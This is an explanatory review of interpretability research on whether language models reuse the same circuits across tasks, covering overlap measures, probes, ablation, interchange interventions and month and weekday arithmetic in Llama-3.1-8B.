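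Merullo and colleagues also checked tasks they expected to differ. Of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's greater-than circuit, three were in the names circuit and four in the colours circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components with both, all mover heads.

The researchers then made four heads attend to the two wrong colours in the colours task. Three were the inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the score of any word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. This gain alone is weak evidence, because the intervention itself identified the wrong colours. But changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. This is evidence that the shared heads interact in the same way in both tasks, which counting shared heads can't show.

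The overlap was smaller in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their top ten heads, ranked by direct effect on the output, in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several heads that mattered for the names task in GPT-2 XL still behaved as mover heads on the colours task, so the model seems to have many heads that can do the same job and to rely on different ones for each task.

The successor heads of Gould and colleagues are closer to arithmetic, since moving to the next item in a sequence amounts to adding one. To find them, Gould and colleagues sent each token through the first MLP and a single head, then converted the head's output directly into scores. The head passed on a token if the next item scored higher than any other item in the sequence. It counted as a successor head if it passed on more than half of the tokens in a set covering numerals, number words, ordinals, letters,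 days and months. In 64 numbered lists from real text, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B was always the head that contributed most directly to the right next number.

Gould and colleagues also measured how much this head improved the model's predictions on ordinary text. Succession accounted for only 38% of the improvement, and acronyms, copying and predicting larger numbers accounted for much of the rest.

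The head also may not treat all sequences alike. Gould and colleagues found ten directions in its input, one for each last digit, and tried to change its output by swapping one direction for another. When the new digit was larger than the old one, this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. It failed for days and letters. The head may therefore use something other than these digit directions to find a weekday's place in the week.

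Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, identified such a head as part of a larger circuit. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which people were born in February, March and April, and on versions with numerals or number words in place of the months. They removed components one by one, keeping those whose removal took performance below 80% of the original. All three circuits contained the heads in the table below, which gives the drop in performance when each one was removed.

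| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | Detects neighbouring members of a sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| Layer 7, head 11 | Passes this to the last position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Layer 9, head 1 | Favours the next member | 35% | 28% | 43% |

The MLP in layer 9 mattered more than any of these heads, with drops of over 90%. For most prompts, the right answer first became the model's leading candidate after this MLP. So GPT-2 small appears to use the same parts to count in numbers and in months.

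Lan and colleagues removed the heads in each sequence circuit from Llama-2-7B and tested the model on arithmetic. The model got 98% to 100% of two-digit additions wrong, compared with 33% when they removed random heads. For subtraction, the figures were 92% to 96%, compared with 20%. They took this as a sign that counting, addition and subtraction share circuits. The same errors would also occur if the circuits included heads that the model needs for almost any text. The comparison with random heads doesn't rule this out, because most randomly chosen heads aren't needed that widely. A better control would be to remove heads that matter for an unrelated task.

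### Circuits for unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this kind of control on five models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit then consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and once with individual MLP neurons. These are the results with EAP-IG:

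| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Jaccard overlap between different tasks | 0.56 on average | near zero for most pairs |

At the level of heads and blocks, the circuit for addition varies little from one sum to the next, but it also differs little from the circuit for science questions. Removing either circuit damages a given task about equally. An overlap of 0.56 between two such circuits is therefore no evidence that their tasks have anything in common, even though it is ten times what chance would produce with a top-10% cut-off.

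Much of the overlap between circuits consists of MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Two tasks can need the same MLP block without sharing any neurons in it.

The chance figure is also misleading when a method favours one type of component. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, which make up only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components. A top-10% circuit in that model has 23 components. If two such circuits each contain 22 MLP blocks, they must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. A fair baseline would draw random sets with the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks.

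The circuits found also depend on the method. Li and Subramani repeated the work with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. The main contrast between components and neurons held with both methods, and also when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

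Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This criticism applies more to Lan and colleagues' arithmetic results than to Merullo and colleagues' work, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads in their main comparison, found little overlap with two other tasks, and tested how the shared heads interact.

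For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components that both circuits contained from those that only one did, this time counting only components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the shared components did the most damage for every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other five tasks. Addition therefore seems to depend on some heads or blocks that most tasks need less. Part of the gap may arise because addition is easier to disrupt, as it was in Llama-2-7B, where removing random heads caused errors in a third of the sums but only 3% of simple counting sequences.

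Neurons are more promising for detecting reuse, because unrelated tasks share few neurons. The only two tasks with a clear overlap were the easy and hard science questions, which come from the same benchmark. If month arithmetic and plain sums shared many neurons, that overlap would be harder to dismiss than a shared MLP block. But few neurons recur from prompt to prompt even within a task. This would make sense if the model uses different heuristics for different sums, as Nikankin and colleagues propose. A fair comparison would then need to match prompts by their operands and results, comparing "August plus six months" with 8 + 6 rather than with an arbitrary sum.

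### How the dataset shapes the circuit

A circuit also depends on which prompts the researcher puts together. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by extracting a single circuit from a dataset that was half addition and half questions about objects in boxes. They kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
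|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works for both tasks, though neither task's own circuit works for the other, because the method combined two mechanisms into one circuit. Of its connections, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 28% in both. Finding one circuit that is faithful to a mixture of calendar questions and plain sums would therefore not be evidence that the model has one adder.

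Conversely, a single task may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, difficulty or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models, both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one transferred, and in 7 neither did. Addition circuits transferred comparatively well, both ways in three of five pairs and one way in the other two, but all five pairs came from one model.

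Overlap predicted these failures poorly. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's prompts, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

Sun asked a similar question about addition alone. He divided sums into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and ranked all of Gemma 2 2B's connections by their importance for each group. He then linked groups whose rankings correlated above a chosen threshold. At 0.4, all 64 groups formed one family. At 0.6, they split into about five, and sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. In some cases, swapping the order of the numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Whether Gemma 2 2B has one addition circuit or five depends on how much similarity we require,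 and any claim that another task reuses "the" addition circuit depends on the same choice.

### When low overlap hides reuse

Low overlap can be misleading too. Suppose a calendar question and a plain sum each depend on 1,000 neurons, but only 50 of these do the adding. The others recognise "August", read digits, or turn the result into a month or a numeral. If the two tasks share only the 50 adding neurons, their Jaccard overlap is 50/1,950, or about 0.026. The tasks would look almost unrelated, even though the model reuses its entire adder. The overlap would be lower still if the circuits included more neurons that belong to only one task.

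A few components can matter out of proportion to their number. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols, varied how often two of the symbols occurred, and searched for attention heads that carried the effect of these counts to the model's answer. In a second task, which used ordinary sentences, the model was given sixteen reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and was asked to judge whether one state had more support. Removing eight of the model's 384 heads (about 2%), chosen using only the symbol strings, lowered accuracy on the second task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads evidently contribute to both tasks, but the drop is modest, so much of the model's performance on the reports must depend on other components.

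A shared head may still do different things in each task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared the heads that help a model carry out a task when the prompt gives an instruction and when it gives examples. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for both prompt styles, and these shared heads produced the same outputs. When different tasks used the same head, its outputs often differed. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared head's role can differ between tasks. The head may respond to different facts, or later components may use its output differently.

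To test for reuse, researchers therefore need to select components on one task and test the same components on the other, as Li, Khargonekar and Shen did. If they had selected new heads for the reports, they would have learned only that each task depends on some heads.

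## What probes and interventions can prove about reuse

Removing a set of attention heads can show that two tasks depend on them, but not what the heads contribute. A head that helps with both "6 + 8 =" and "six months after August" might pass along the 6, or it might only mark the end of the question. To show that a model does the same addition in both, researchers have to find where it represents 6, 8 and 14 and check that its later layers use those representations.

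### How a Fourier probe works

A Fourier probe tests whether an activation contains a number's position on a circle. Feucht and colleagues trained such probes on prompts of the form "a + b =", using the residual stream at the equals sign. For each period T, they fitted a list of weights w and a constant β so that

w · h + β ≈ sin(2π(a + b)/T)

where h is the activation, and w · h multiplies each of its entries by a weight and adds the results. A second probe did the same for the cosine. For 8 + 5 and a period of 10, the sum 13 is at 108°, so the two targets are 0.95 and −0.31. Feucht and colleagues tried every period up to 150. The probes worked best for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and less sharply for longer ones.

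A probe can do some of the arithmetic itself. If the residual stream held 8 and 5 as distances along two separate lines, a linear probe could output 13 by adding them, even if the model never did. This is harder when numbers are stored as angles on circles, because adding angles requires multiplying parts of the activation together, which a linear probe can't do. So if a Fourier probe can read the sum, some nonlinear part of the model has probably already combined the two numbers.

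A probe can also memorise its training examples. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 weights, one for each entry of the residual stream, but there are only 144 questions about adding one to twelve months, so it could fit almost any targets. Engels and colleagues addressed this problem in their circular probes by first reducing the activations to five dimensions. A better remedy for studying reuse is to train the probe on plain sums and test it on the month questions.

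If that probe reads 14 from "six months after August", the two tasks encode the sum in roughly the same directions, so they share a representation. But the probe has to distinguish 14 from 2, the number of February. The period-10 circle separates them, with 14 at 144° and 2 at 72°, but the period-2 circle doesn't because both numbers are even.

### Structure without use

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Later layers might not use the directions the probe found, or might use them only in another kind of task. A pattern in the activations can also look meaningful but be useless even to a probe. In one LSTM, the period-10 signal was stronger than in a transformer, but a probe could not recover the last digit from it.

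Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen with any period, using a simple construction. For period 10, write each number as r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and place it on a line at the position

A·r + B·m

If a number's position is A times its last digit plus B times its tens digit, the strength of the period-10 signal depends only on A. With A = 1 and B = 0.01, the numbers 4, 14 and 94 sit at 4.00, 4.01 and 4.09, well away from 13 at 3.01, so the last digit is easy to read. With A = 1 and B = 1, the numbers 4, 13, 22, 31 and 40 all sit at 4, so their last digits are impossible to tell apart even though the signal is just as strong.

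A linear probe works only if numbers with different last digits lie much farther apart than numbers that share one. The LSTM did about a hundred times worse than the transformer on this measure.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on altered text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs overall, the periodic signals remained, but probe scores fell to chance. Swapping numbers between passages lowered the score for the last digit from 85 to 29 (0 is chance), and allowing only one number per passage lowered it to 45. So a code that probes can read depends on the words and other numbers around each number, not only on how often it occurs.

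Two tasks may therefore both show period-10 structure just because both involve numbers. The usable code does seem to matter for arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues then trained these models on sums of six and nine digits, the one that had learned from normal text improved markedly faster than the one that had learned from random numbers. But using random numbers also removed everything else that text teaches about quantities, so the code may not explain the whole difference.

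### One helix, five other tasks

Kantamneni and Tegmark asked whether the helix they had found for addition also matters for other tasks. Subhash Kantamneni's post lists five: subtracting 23, dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, multiplying by 1.5, finding the remainder after division by 2, and solving "x − a = 0" for x. For each task, they fitted a helix with nine parameters to the activations at the number's token, patched it into the model, and measured how far it restored the right answer.

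Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with principal component analysis (PCA), a method that assumes nothing about numbers. PCA finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and they kept the first nine. The helix had an effect on all five tasks, but PCA did better on the division, the multiplication and the equation. The equation is the most surprising, since its solution is *a* itself and the model only has to copy it. They conclude that numbers may have further structure that a helix doesn't capture.

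The test gives limited evidence of reuse. It fits a new helix for each task, so it shows that number representations have a similar shape across tasks, but not that they lie along the same directions. The test also examines the representation of a number before the model has computed anything with it. A transformer reads "47 − 23" from left to right, so it processes the 47 before it reaches the minus sign. Unless earlier text indicates the task, the model must represent the 47 the same way in a subtraction as in an addition, but what it does with the 47 afterwards could still be entirely different.

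### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes part of a model's computation to test whether a task depends on it. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed only the helix's dimensions from a number's activation, performance on addition fell about as much as when they removed the whole activation. Almost everything the model uses from that activation for addition must therefore be in those few dimensions. The post reports this result only for addition, so we can't tell from it whether the other tasks depend on the helix as much.

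A drop in performance may only mean that the intervention damaged the model. Li and colleagues guard against this by scoring removal and recovery separately. In their experiment, strings of symbols contain the symbol B either 50 or 150 times. The removal score is the share of the count's effect on the answer that disappears when they ablate some heads. For the recovery score, they replace the heads' outputs with averages from strings with the other count and measure how closely this reproduces the effect.

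When the Bs came first in the string, a single head scored 0.91 for removal and 0.97 for recovery. When they came last, the method picked twelve heads, which scored only 0.66 and 0.76. Random heads from the same layers scored below 0.1 on both. The two scores can also differ when heads compensate for one another, because removing one head may then have little effect on the answer even though changing its output still changes the answer.

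Steering sets a variable to a value that the researcher chooses. Feucht and colleagues use their Fourier probes for this. The sine and cosine probes together give the activation's current point on a circle, at some distance r from the centre. The researchers then shift the activation until the probes read

(αr sin θ, αr cos θ)

where θ is the target number's angle and α sets the strength. To change a sum from 7 to 6 on the period-10 circle, they would move the point from 252° to 216°, and make the matching change on the other circles. If the probes come from plain sums and the steering changes the answers to calendar questions in the predicted way, then the shared directions affect the output as well as being readable.

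Steering can push the model into states it never reaches by itself. Feucht and colleagues used an α of 10, which moves the point to ten times its original distance from the centre. They take the need for such strong steering as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the later layers.

### Swapping one variable at a time

An interchange intervention takes the new value from a real run instead of inventing one. It is activation patching, from a source prompt into an original prompt, narrowed to a single variable. Copying the whole residual stream would bring the operands, the sum and everything else with it, so researchers need the directions that carry that variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way of learning these directions. If h_o is the activation on the original prompt and h_c the activation on the source prompt, the patched activation is

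h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

The columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. Rᵀh_o gives the original activation's coordinates along them, and Rᵀh_c gives the source's. The formula replaces the original's coordinates with the source's and leaves the rest of the original activation unchanged. For example, suppose the stream had only three entries, with h_o = (7, 2, 5) and h_c = (6, 9, 1), and R's only column were (1, 0, 0). The result would be (6, 2, 5).

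To train R, researchers start with a hypothesis about the algorithm, for example, that the model computes the sum of two operands. The hypothesis predicts an output for every swap. Training adjusts R to make the predicted outputs more likely while the model's weights stay frozen. The table gives the predictions for the prompts "3 + 4 =" and "5 + 1 =".

| Variable swapped | Into 3 + 4, from 5 + 1 | Into 5 + 1, from 3 + 4 |
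|---|---|---|
| First operand | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Second operand | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Sum | 6 | 7 |

Without a swap, "3 + 4 =" gives 7 and the second prompt gives 6. Each swap into the first prompt should produce a different number, so the output indicates which variable the patch carried over. Repeating the swaps at every layer can also show where the model adds the numbers. Swapping an operand at the last token position should work until the model has added the two numbers, and swapping the sum should work from then on.

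Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of test pairs for which the model's output matches the prediction. For plain sums in Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues reached an IIA of 96.6% for the sum, using 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, but only 61.7% and 63.8% for the two operands. They used only sums that the model gets right, so its mistakes don't explain the gap. The operands seem hard to separate at the last position, perhaps because the model has already begun to combine them.

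### Searches that can fit anything

DAS searches for directions that make a hypothesis fit the network, so it might succeed even when the hypothesis is false. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen if the search can replace the linear map R with any function. Its main assumptions are that every input produces a different activation at each layer, and that every possible output has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its activation, run the hypothesised algorithm itself, and write in an activation that gives the required answer. Almost any algorithm would appear to fit the network, because the map would be doing the computation.

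Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task of naming who receives an object in a sentence. Their maps, which were small invertible neural networks, reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training to the end. A linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance but was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may have learned some of the task itself.

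The usual reply is that DAS uses only linear maps, which the proof doesn't cover. Sutter and colleagues accept this restriction where there is reason to think that the model stores the variable linearly. The restriction is also only a minor limitation for numbers stored on circles. An angle is not a linear function of the activation, but each circle lies in a plane, so swapping both coordinates in that plane swaps the angle too.

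Overfitting is still possible. When Sutter and colleagues tested one of their flexible maps on names absent from its training data, its IIA was low. The matrix R for plain sums has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries. Feucht and colleagues trained each such matrix on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 other pairs drawn from the same pool of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B answers only about 188 of their month questions correctly, so nearly every question in the test pairs must also have appeared in training. Swaps between tasks are a stricter test because the matrices for months and for plain sums were each trained on only one task.

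### Dormant pathways

A patch might also change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when two directions in an MLP's activations combine. One direction differs between the prompts but has no effect on later parts of the model. The other could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts, so it doesn't normally make their answers differ.

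Suppose the activation is (1, 0) on the source prompt and (−1, 0) on the original, where the first entry has no effect on the answer and the second is dormant. A search might settle on the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. Swapping the coordinate along this diagonal adds (1, 1) to the original activation, which becomes (0, 1), and the answer changes. The researchers appear to have found the variable that the model uses, but their swap created one by activating the dormant entry, which was 0 on both prompts.

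Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to naming who receives an object. They found others in a task about recalling facts. They consider the residual stream a safer place to patch, and recommend checking a direction's role with further experiments instead of relying on its effect on the output.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these cases illusions. The test for an illusion is to patch only the part of the direction that can affect later layers, and see whether most of the effect disappears. The paper applies this test to a tiny network that copies its input through a single hidden unit. Patching that unit with its value for an input of 5 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the part that can affect later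 layers gives 1.8, so the test wrongly labels the effect an illusion, even though the network copies its input through that unit.

Wu and colleagues also question how much the GPT-2 example shows. In their replication, the best direction in the MLP activations had an IIA of 4%, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as meaning that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the patch narrowed the gap between the scores of the two names, which can shrink by half without changing any answers.

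The reply shows that the proposed test can fail, but not that dormant pathways are harmless. If a patch creates a variable, the result shows what the later layers could respond to, whereas a claim of reuse is about what they normally do. Patching in the residual stream, as Feucht and colleagues did, reduces the risk of activating a dormant pathway. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reduces it further by choosing subspaces that vary nearly independently of each other, without regard to their effect on the output, so mixing their contents is less likely to produce an activation that the model never has. Ablation provides another check, because removing a pathway that is dormant on ordinary prompts shouldn't lower accuracy on them.

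### Finished answers and shared readouts

In the table above, moving the sum from "5 + 1 =" into "3 + 4 =" should produce 6, which is also the source prompt's answer. A patch that carried over an answer ready for output would have the same effect. Wu and colleagues make this criticism of the experiment on facts, where the search could succeed by finding any direction that returns the source's answer. They add that the search was trained on a single pair of facts, so nothing in the training favored a more general solution.

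Swapping an operand avoids the problem, because neither prompt has 9 as its answer. Swapping a sum between tasks can also avoid it. A finished answer from "6 + 8 =" would make a month question end in "14", while a sum that the model still has to convert would give "February". Questions about the time of day separate these two explanations only when the sum passes midnight. Seven hours after 20:00 is 03:00, while 20 + 7 is 27, but four hours after 18:00 is 22:00, and 18 + 4 is also 22.

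Swapping sums between the tasks can succeed even if the model has two separate adders, as long as both write their results in the same directions. The layers that turn 14 into "February" would work on a 14 from either adder, even though the tasks share only a number format.

A stricter test would swap operands between tasks. If we replace the model's representation of March in "four months after March" with its representation of the first 5 in "5 + 1 =", the model should answer September, because 5 + 4 = 9. That answer would show that whatever adds the months can also take a number from a plain sum as input. Two separate adders with the same input and output formats would also pass, so we would still need to find the neurons that do the addition.

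### Controls for a claim of shared computation

To show reuse, swaps between two tasks should work in both directions. Moving a sum from an addition prompt into a month question shows that the later steps of the month task can use it, but not that the model normally produces such a number when it answers questions about months. The reverse swap tests whether it does. Transfer can be much stronger in one direction, as Li and colleagues found with their strings of symbols. Heads chosen on strings where the Bs came last had a recovery score of 0.96 on strings where the Bs came first, but the reverse transfer scored only 0.13. That comparison was between a set of twelve heads and a single head, but with eight heads in each set, scores for transfer between arrangements still ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.

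The predicted output of a swap should also differ from both prompts' ordinary answers, as it does in the operand swaps. If a swap between tasks uses "6 + 8 =" as its source and the predicted output is February, the month question's ordinary answer should be a different month. Otherwise a patch that did nothing would count as a success.

Researchers also need to compare the overlap between two tasks' subspaces with the overlap between random ones. Feucht and colleagues measure the overlap between the subspaces that DAS finds for two tasks by averaging the cosines of the angles between them, so 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means that one contains the other. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream would score about 0.05. This baseline may be too low, because the search begins within the directions that account for at least 90% of the variation in the activations.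 If there were 256 such directions and both tasks shared them, random subspaces within them would score about 0.2. A fairer baseline would therefore use random subspaces drawn from these directions. Patching those random subspaces should also leave the answers largely unchanged.

Ablations need an unrelated task as a control. If removing the neurons that add plain numbers ruins performance on calendar questions, it should leave performance on, say, questions about capital cities mostly intact. The control task should be about as easy to disrupt as the calendar questions, because otherwise it may survive only because it is harder to disrupt. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layer gives a second comparison.

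Finally, the result should hold for wordings that weren't used to find the subspace or the neurons. A search on a single template could pick up something specific to that template, such as the phrase that introduces the answer. Li and colleagues tested the same attention heads after rewording the cue before the answer, and the heads still scored 0.64 to 0.93 for removal and 0.70 to 0.96 for recovery. The model must also be able to answer the new wording before the ablation, because an ablation can't reveal much if accuracy is already close to chance.

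## Months, weekdays and hours: swapping sums between tasks

Feucht and colleagues made swaps of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, using three cyclic tasks and plain addition. The cyclic questions start from every month, weekday and hour, with offsets of up to twice the length of the cycle, so the month questions go as far as twenty-four months after December.

| Task | Example | Questions | Accuracy | Sum within one cycle | Sum beyond one cycle |
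|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | What month is six months after August? | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | What day is two days after Friday? | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | It is now 18:00. What time will it be in four hours? | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Addition | 6 + 8 = | 10,000 | 97.2% | – | – |

The last two columns count January and Monday as 1. "Four months after January" gives a sum of 5, which is within the year, while "four months after November" gives 15, which wraps round to March. Both are a 120° turn on a circle of months, so a model that rotated around the circle should find them equally easy. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered every question that stayed within the year, but only 55% of those that went past December. This was the first clue that it treats months as numbers starting at 1. Accuracy also fell as the sum grew, from 68.1% for sums of 13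 to 24 to 30.8% for sums of 25 to 36.

The model's accuracy past December seems to depend on the prompt, though. Engels and colleagues opened their questions with "Let's do some calendar math", and Llama 3 8B, a slightly older model, made only one mistake in 144. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used the same wording with Llama-3.1-8B itself, which got 95% right. Both studies used offsets of one to twelve, so 78 of the 144 questions go past December. Even if all the mistakes in the second study were on those 78, the model got about nine in ten of them right. With the prompts of Feucht and colleagues, it got only two thirds of the questions past December right over the same range of offsets.

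How the answers were scored may also have contributed, since both of the other studies compared only the scores of the twelve months and ignored every other token. Either way, the gap at December is only weak evidence of addition inside the model, though it is a reason to look for it.

### Where the sum appears

To find where the model combines the two numbers, Feucht and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the last token from one question into another, one layer at a time. Suppose the first question is "two days after Monday" and the second is "five days after Thursday". In 81% of swaps at layer 15, the model added the first question's offset to the second question's day, which here gives Saturday. The offset had therefore reached the last token by layer 15, but the weekday had not. From about layer 18, the copy carried over the first question's whole answer, Wednesday.

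Copies made at the weekday's token stopped working after layers 15 to 17, presumably because attention had already moved the weekday to the last position. Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also move the starting day or month to the last token at layers 15 to 17, where their interventions on the circles stopped working. So the addition happens at the last token, in or near layer 18.

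Feucht and colleagues then used DAS, which finds a variable's subspace by training, to swap the starting point, the offset and the result separately. They looked for the starting point and offset just before the MLP in layer 18, and for the result just after it. The subspaces had between 8 and 16 dimensions. The table gives the IIA, the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
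|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For the three cyclic tasks, we would expect this if the MLP in layer 18 takes in two numbers and outputs a third. The evidence is weaker for plain addition, the task the mechanism is supposed to come from. If the operands in plain addition score low because the model has already begun to combine them, layer 18 would do only part of the addition.

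These swaps also can't show whether the result for "six months after August" is February itself or the number 14, converted to February by later layers.

### Sums that cross between tasks

To distinguish these, Feucht and colleagues swapped results between tasks. They combined the result subspaces for addition and months, then replaced a month question's activations in the combined subspace with those from an addition prompt. When the addition prompt was "6 + 8 =" and the question was "What month is three months after January?", the answer changed from April to February, not to "14". The later layers must therefore have received a number and converted it into a month.

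The researchers used only sums up to twice the length of the cycle, because the model handles larger ones badly even without a swap. Even within that range, the swaps became less reliable as the sum grew, and the errors closely matched those the model makes on ordinary month questions. That match is good evidence that the model uses the same conversion for sums from numerals and sums from month questions, since a separate conversion would be unlikely to fail on the same sums in the same way.

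The reverse swap tests whether the model computes the full sum when it answers a month question. August is month 8, so the full sum for "six months after August" is 14. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of that question into an addition prompt such as "3 + 4 =", the model answered 14, which is not the answer to either prompt. Across all the month questions, more than 60% of these swaps at layer 18 produced the full sum, without subtracting 12. If the model had rotated from August to February instead, there would be no 14 to move, and we would expect the swap to produce at best a 2, for the second month. This is the strongest evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds month numbers in the ordinary way.

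Some of the other swaps gave the right sum plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14. The periods of all six circles divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and the model needs some other record of size to tell them apart. The swap replaces only a small subspace, so it might leave the receiving prompt's record of size in place. If that prompt's sum was above 100, the model could combine its hundred with the 14 from the month question. In that case, the extra 100 would come from an incomplete swap rather than an addition error.

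Swaps from hours into addition were already effective at layer 16, before the sum is available. Feucht and colleagues take this to mean that the inputs of an hours question also transfer well to addition, perhaps because hours appear as numerals in the prompt. The swap might then transfer the two operands, which the model adds while processing the receiving prompt. This explanation fits months and weekdays less well, because their swaps were most consistent at layer 18, where the result becomes available.

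Swaps made in later layers transferred the converted hour instead of the sum. For a question like "four hours after 22:00", a swap in the middle layers would transfer 26, while one in later layers would transfer 02. The model therefore seems to hold the unconverted sum for a few layers and then replace it with the answer before writing anything.

Two separate adders that write in the same directions would also pass these tests, so Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that produce the sums. They found 28 in layer 18.

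### A shift of four for weekdays

After swaps from weekdays into addition, the model's answers tended to be too high by four. If Monday is 1, two days after Thursday should give 6, but the model tended to answer 10. For swaps in the reverse direction, Feucht and colleagues therefore assumed that Monday is 5, which predicted the model's answers reasonably well.

An adder can still work when its numbers are all shifted by a constant, if a later step removes the shift. Suppose the model represents Thursday as 8. Adding two days gives 10, which the later step maps to Saturday. It would be more worrying if the numbers had come out in no particular order.

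For their steering experiments, the researchers used another numbering, with Saturday as 0, because it gave the most consistent results. The two numberings are more compatible than they seem. With a shift of four, the sums that lead to Saturday and the six days after it are 10 to 16. Weekday questions mainly use the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where 10 to 16 have the same positions as 0 to 6. The vectors that the model uses to score output tokens are also consistent with this. The vector for Tuesday is most similar to the one for 16, and the vector for Wednesday to the one for 17. Counting Monday as 5 makes these days 6 and 7, which have the same positions as 16 and 17 on all three circles.

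But none of this explains why the shift is four. Feucht and colleagues suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering. Some calendars start on Sunday, but that would only explain a shift of one. They also chose both numberings after seeing how the model behaved. The weekday swaps are therefore weaker evidence than the month swaps, which worked with the obvious numbering from the start. They call this part of their results messy and rely more on the neurons for their claim about weekdays.

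### Correct sums behind wrong answers

The swaps can also show where a wrong answer comes from. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that Llama-3.1-8B gets wrong and moved their results into addition prompts. The model then gave the correct sum 63% of the time, which is about the success rate for swaps from month questions in general. So the model seems to add correctly in these questions, and many of the mistakes must arise afterwards, when it converts the sum to a month.

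That would explain the poor results past December. Sums up to 12 are simple to convert to months: 5 is May and 11 is November. For larger sums, the model must either subtract 12 (or 24 for the largest) or have learned directly that 14, for example, means February.

Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to have a general ability to take remainders, which would be one way to solve the cyclic tasks. Feucht and colleagues asked it questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", meaning the remainder when a + b is divided by k. It did poorly for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they kept the sums within the same range as in the cyclic tasks, the model did worse on these questions. So it is better at finding the month six months after August than at working out (8 + 6) mod 12, though the second question states the calculation.

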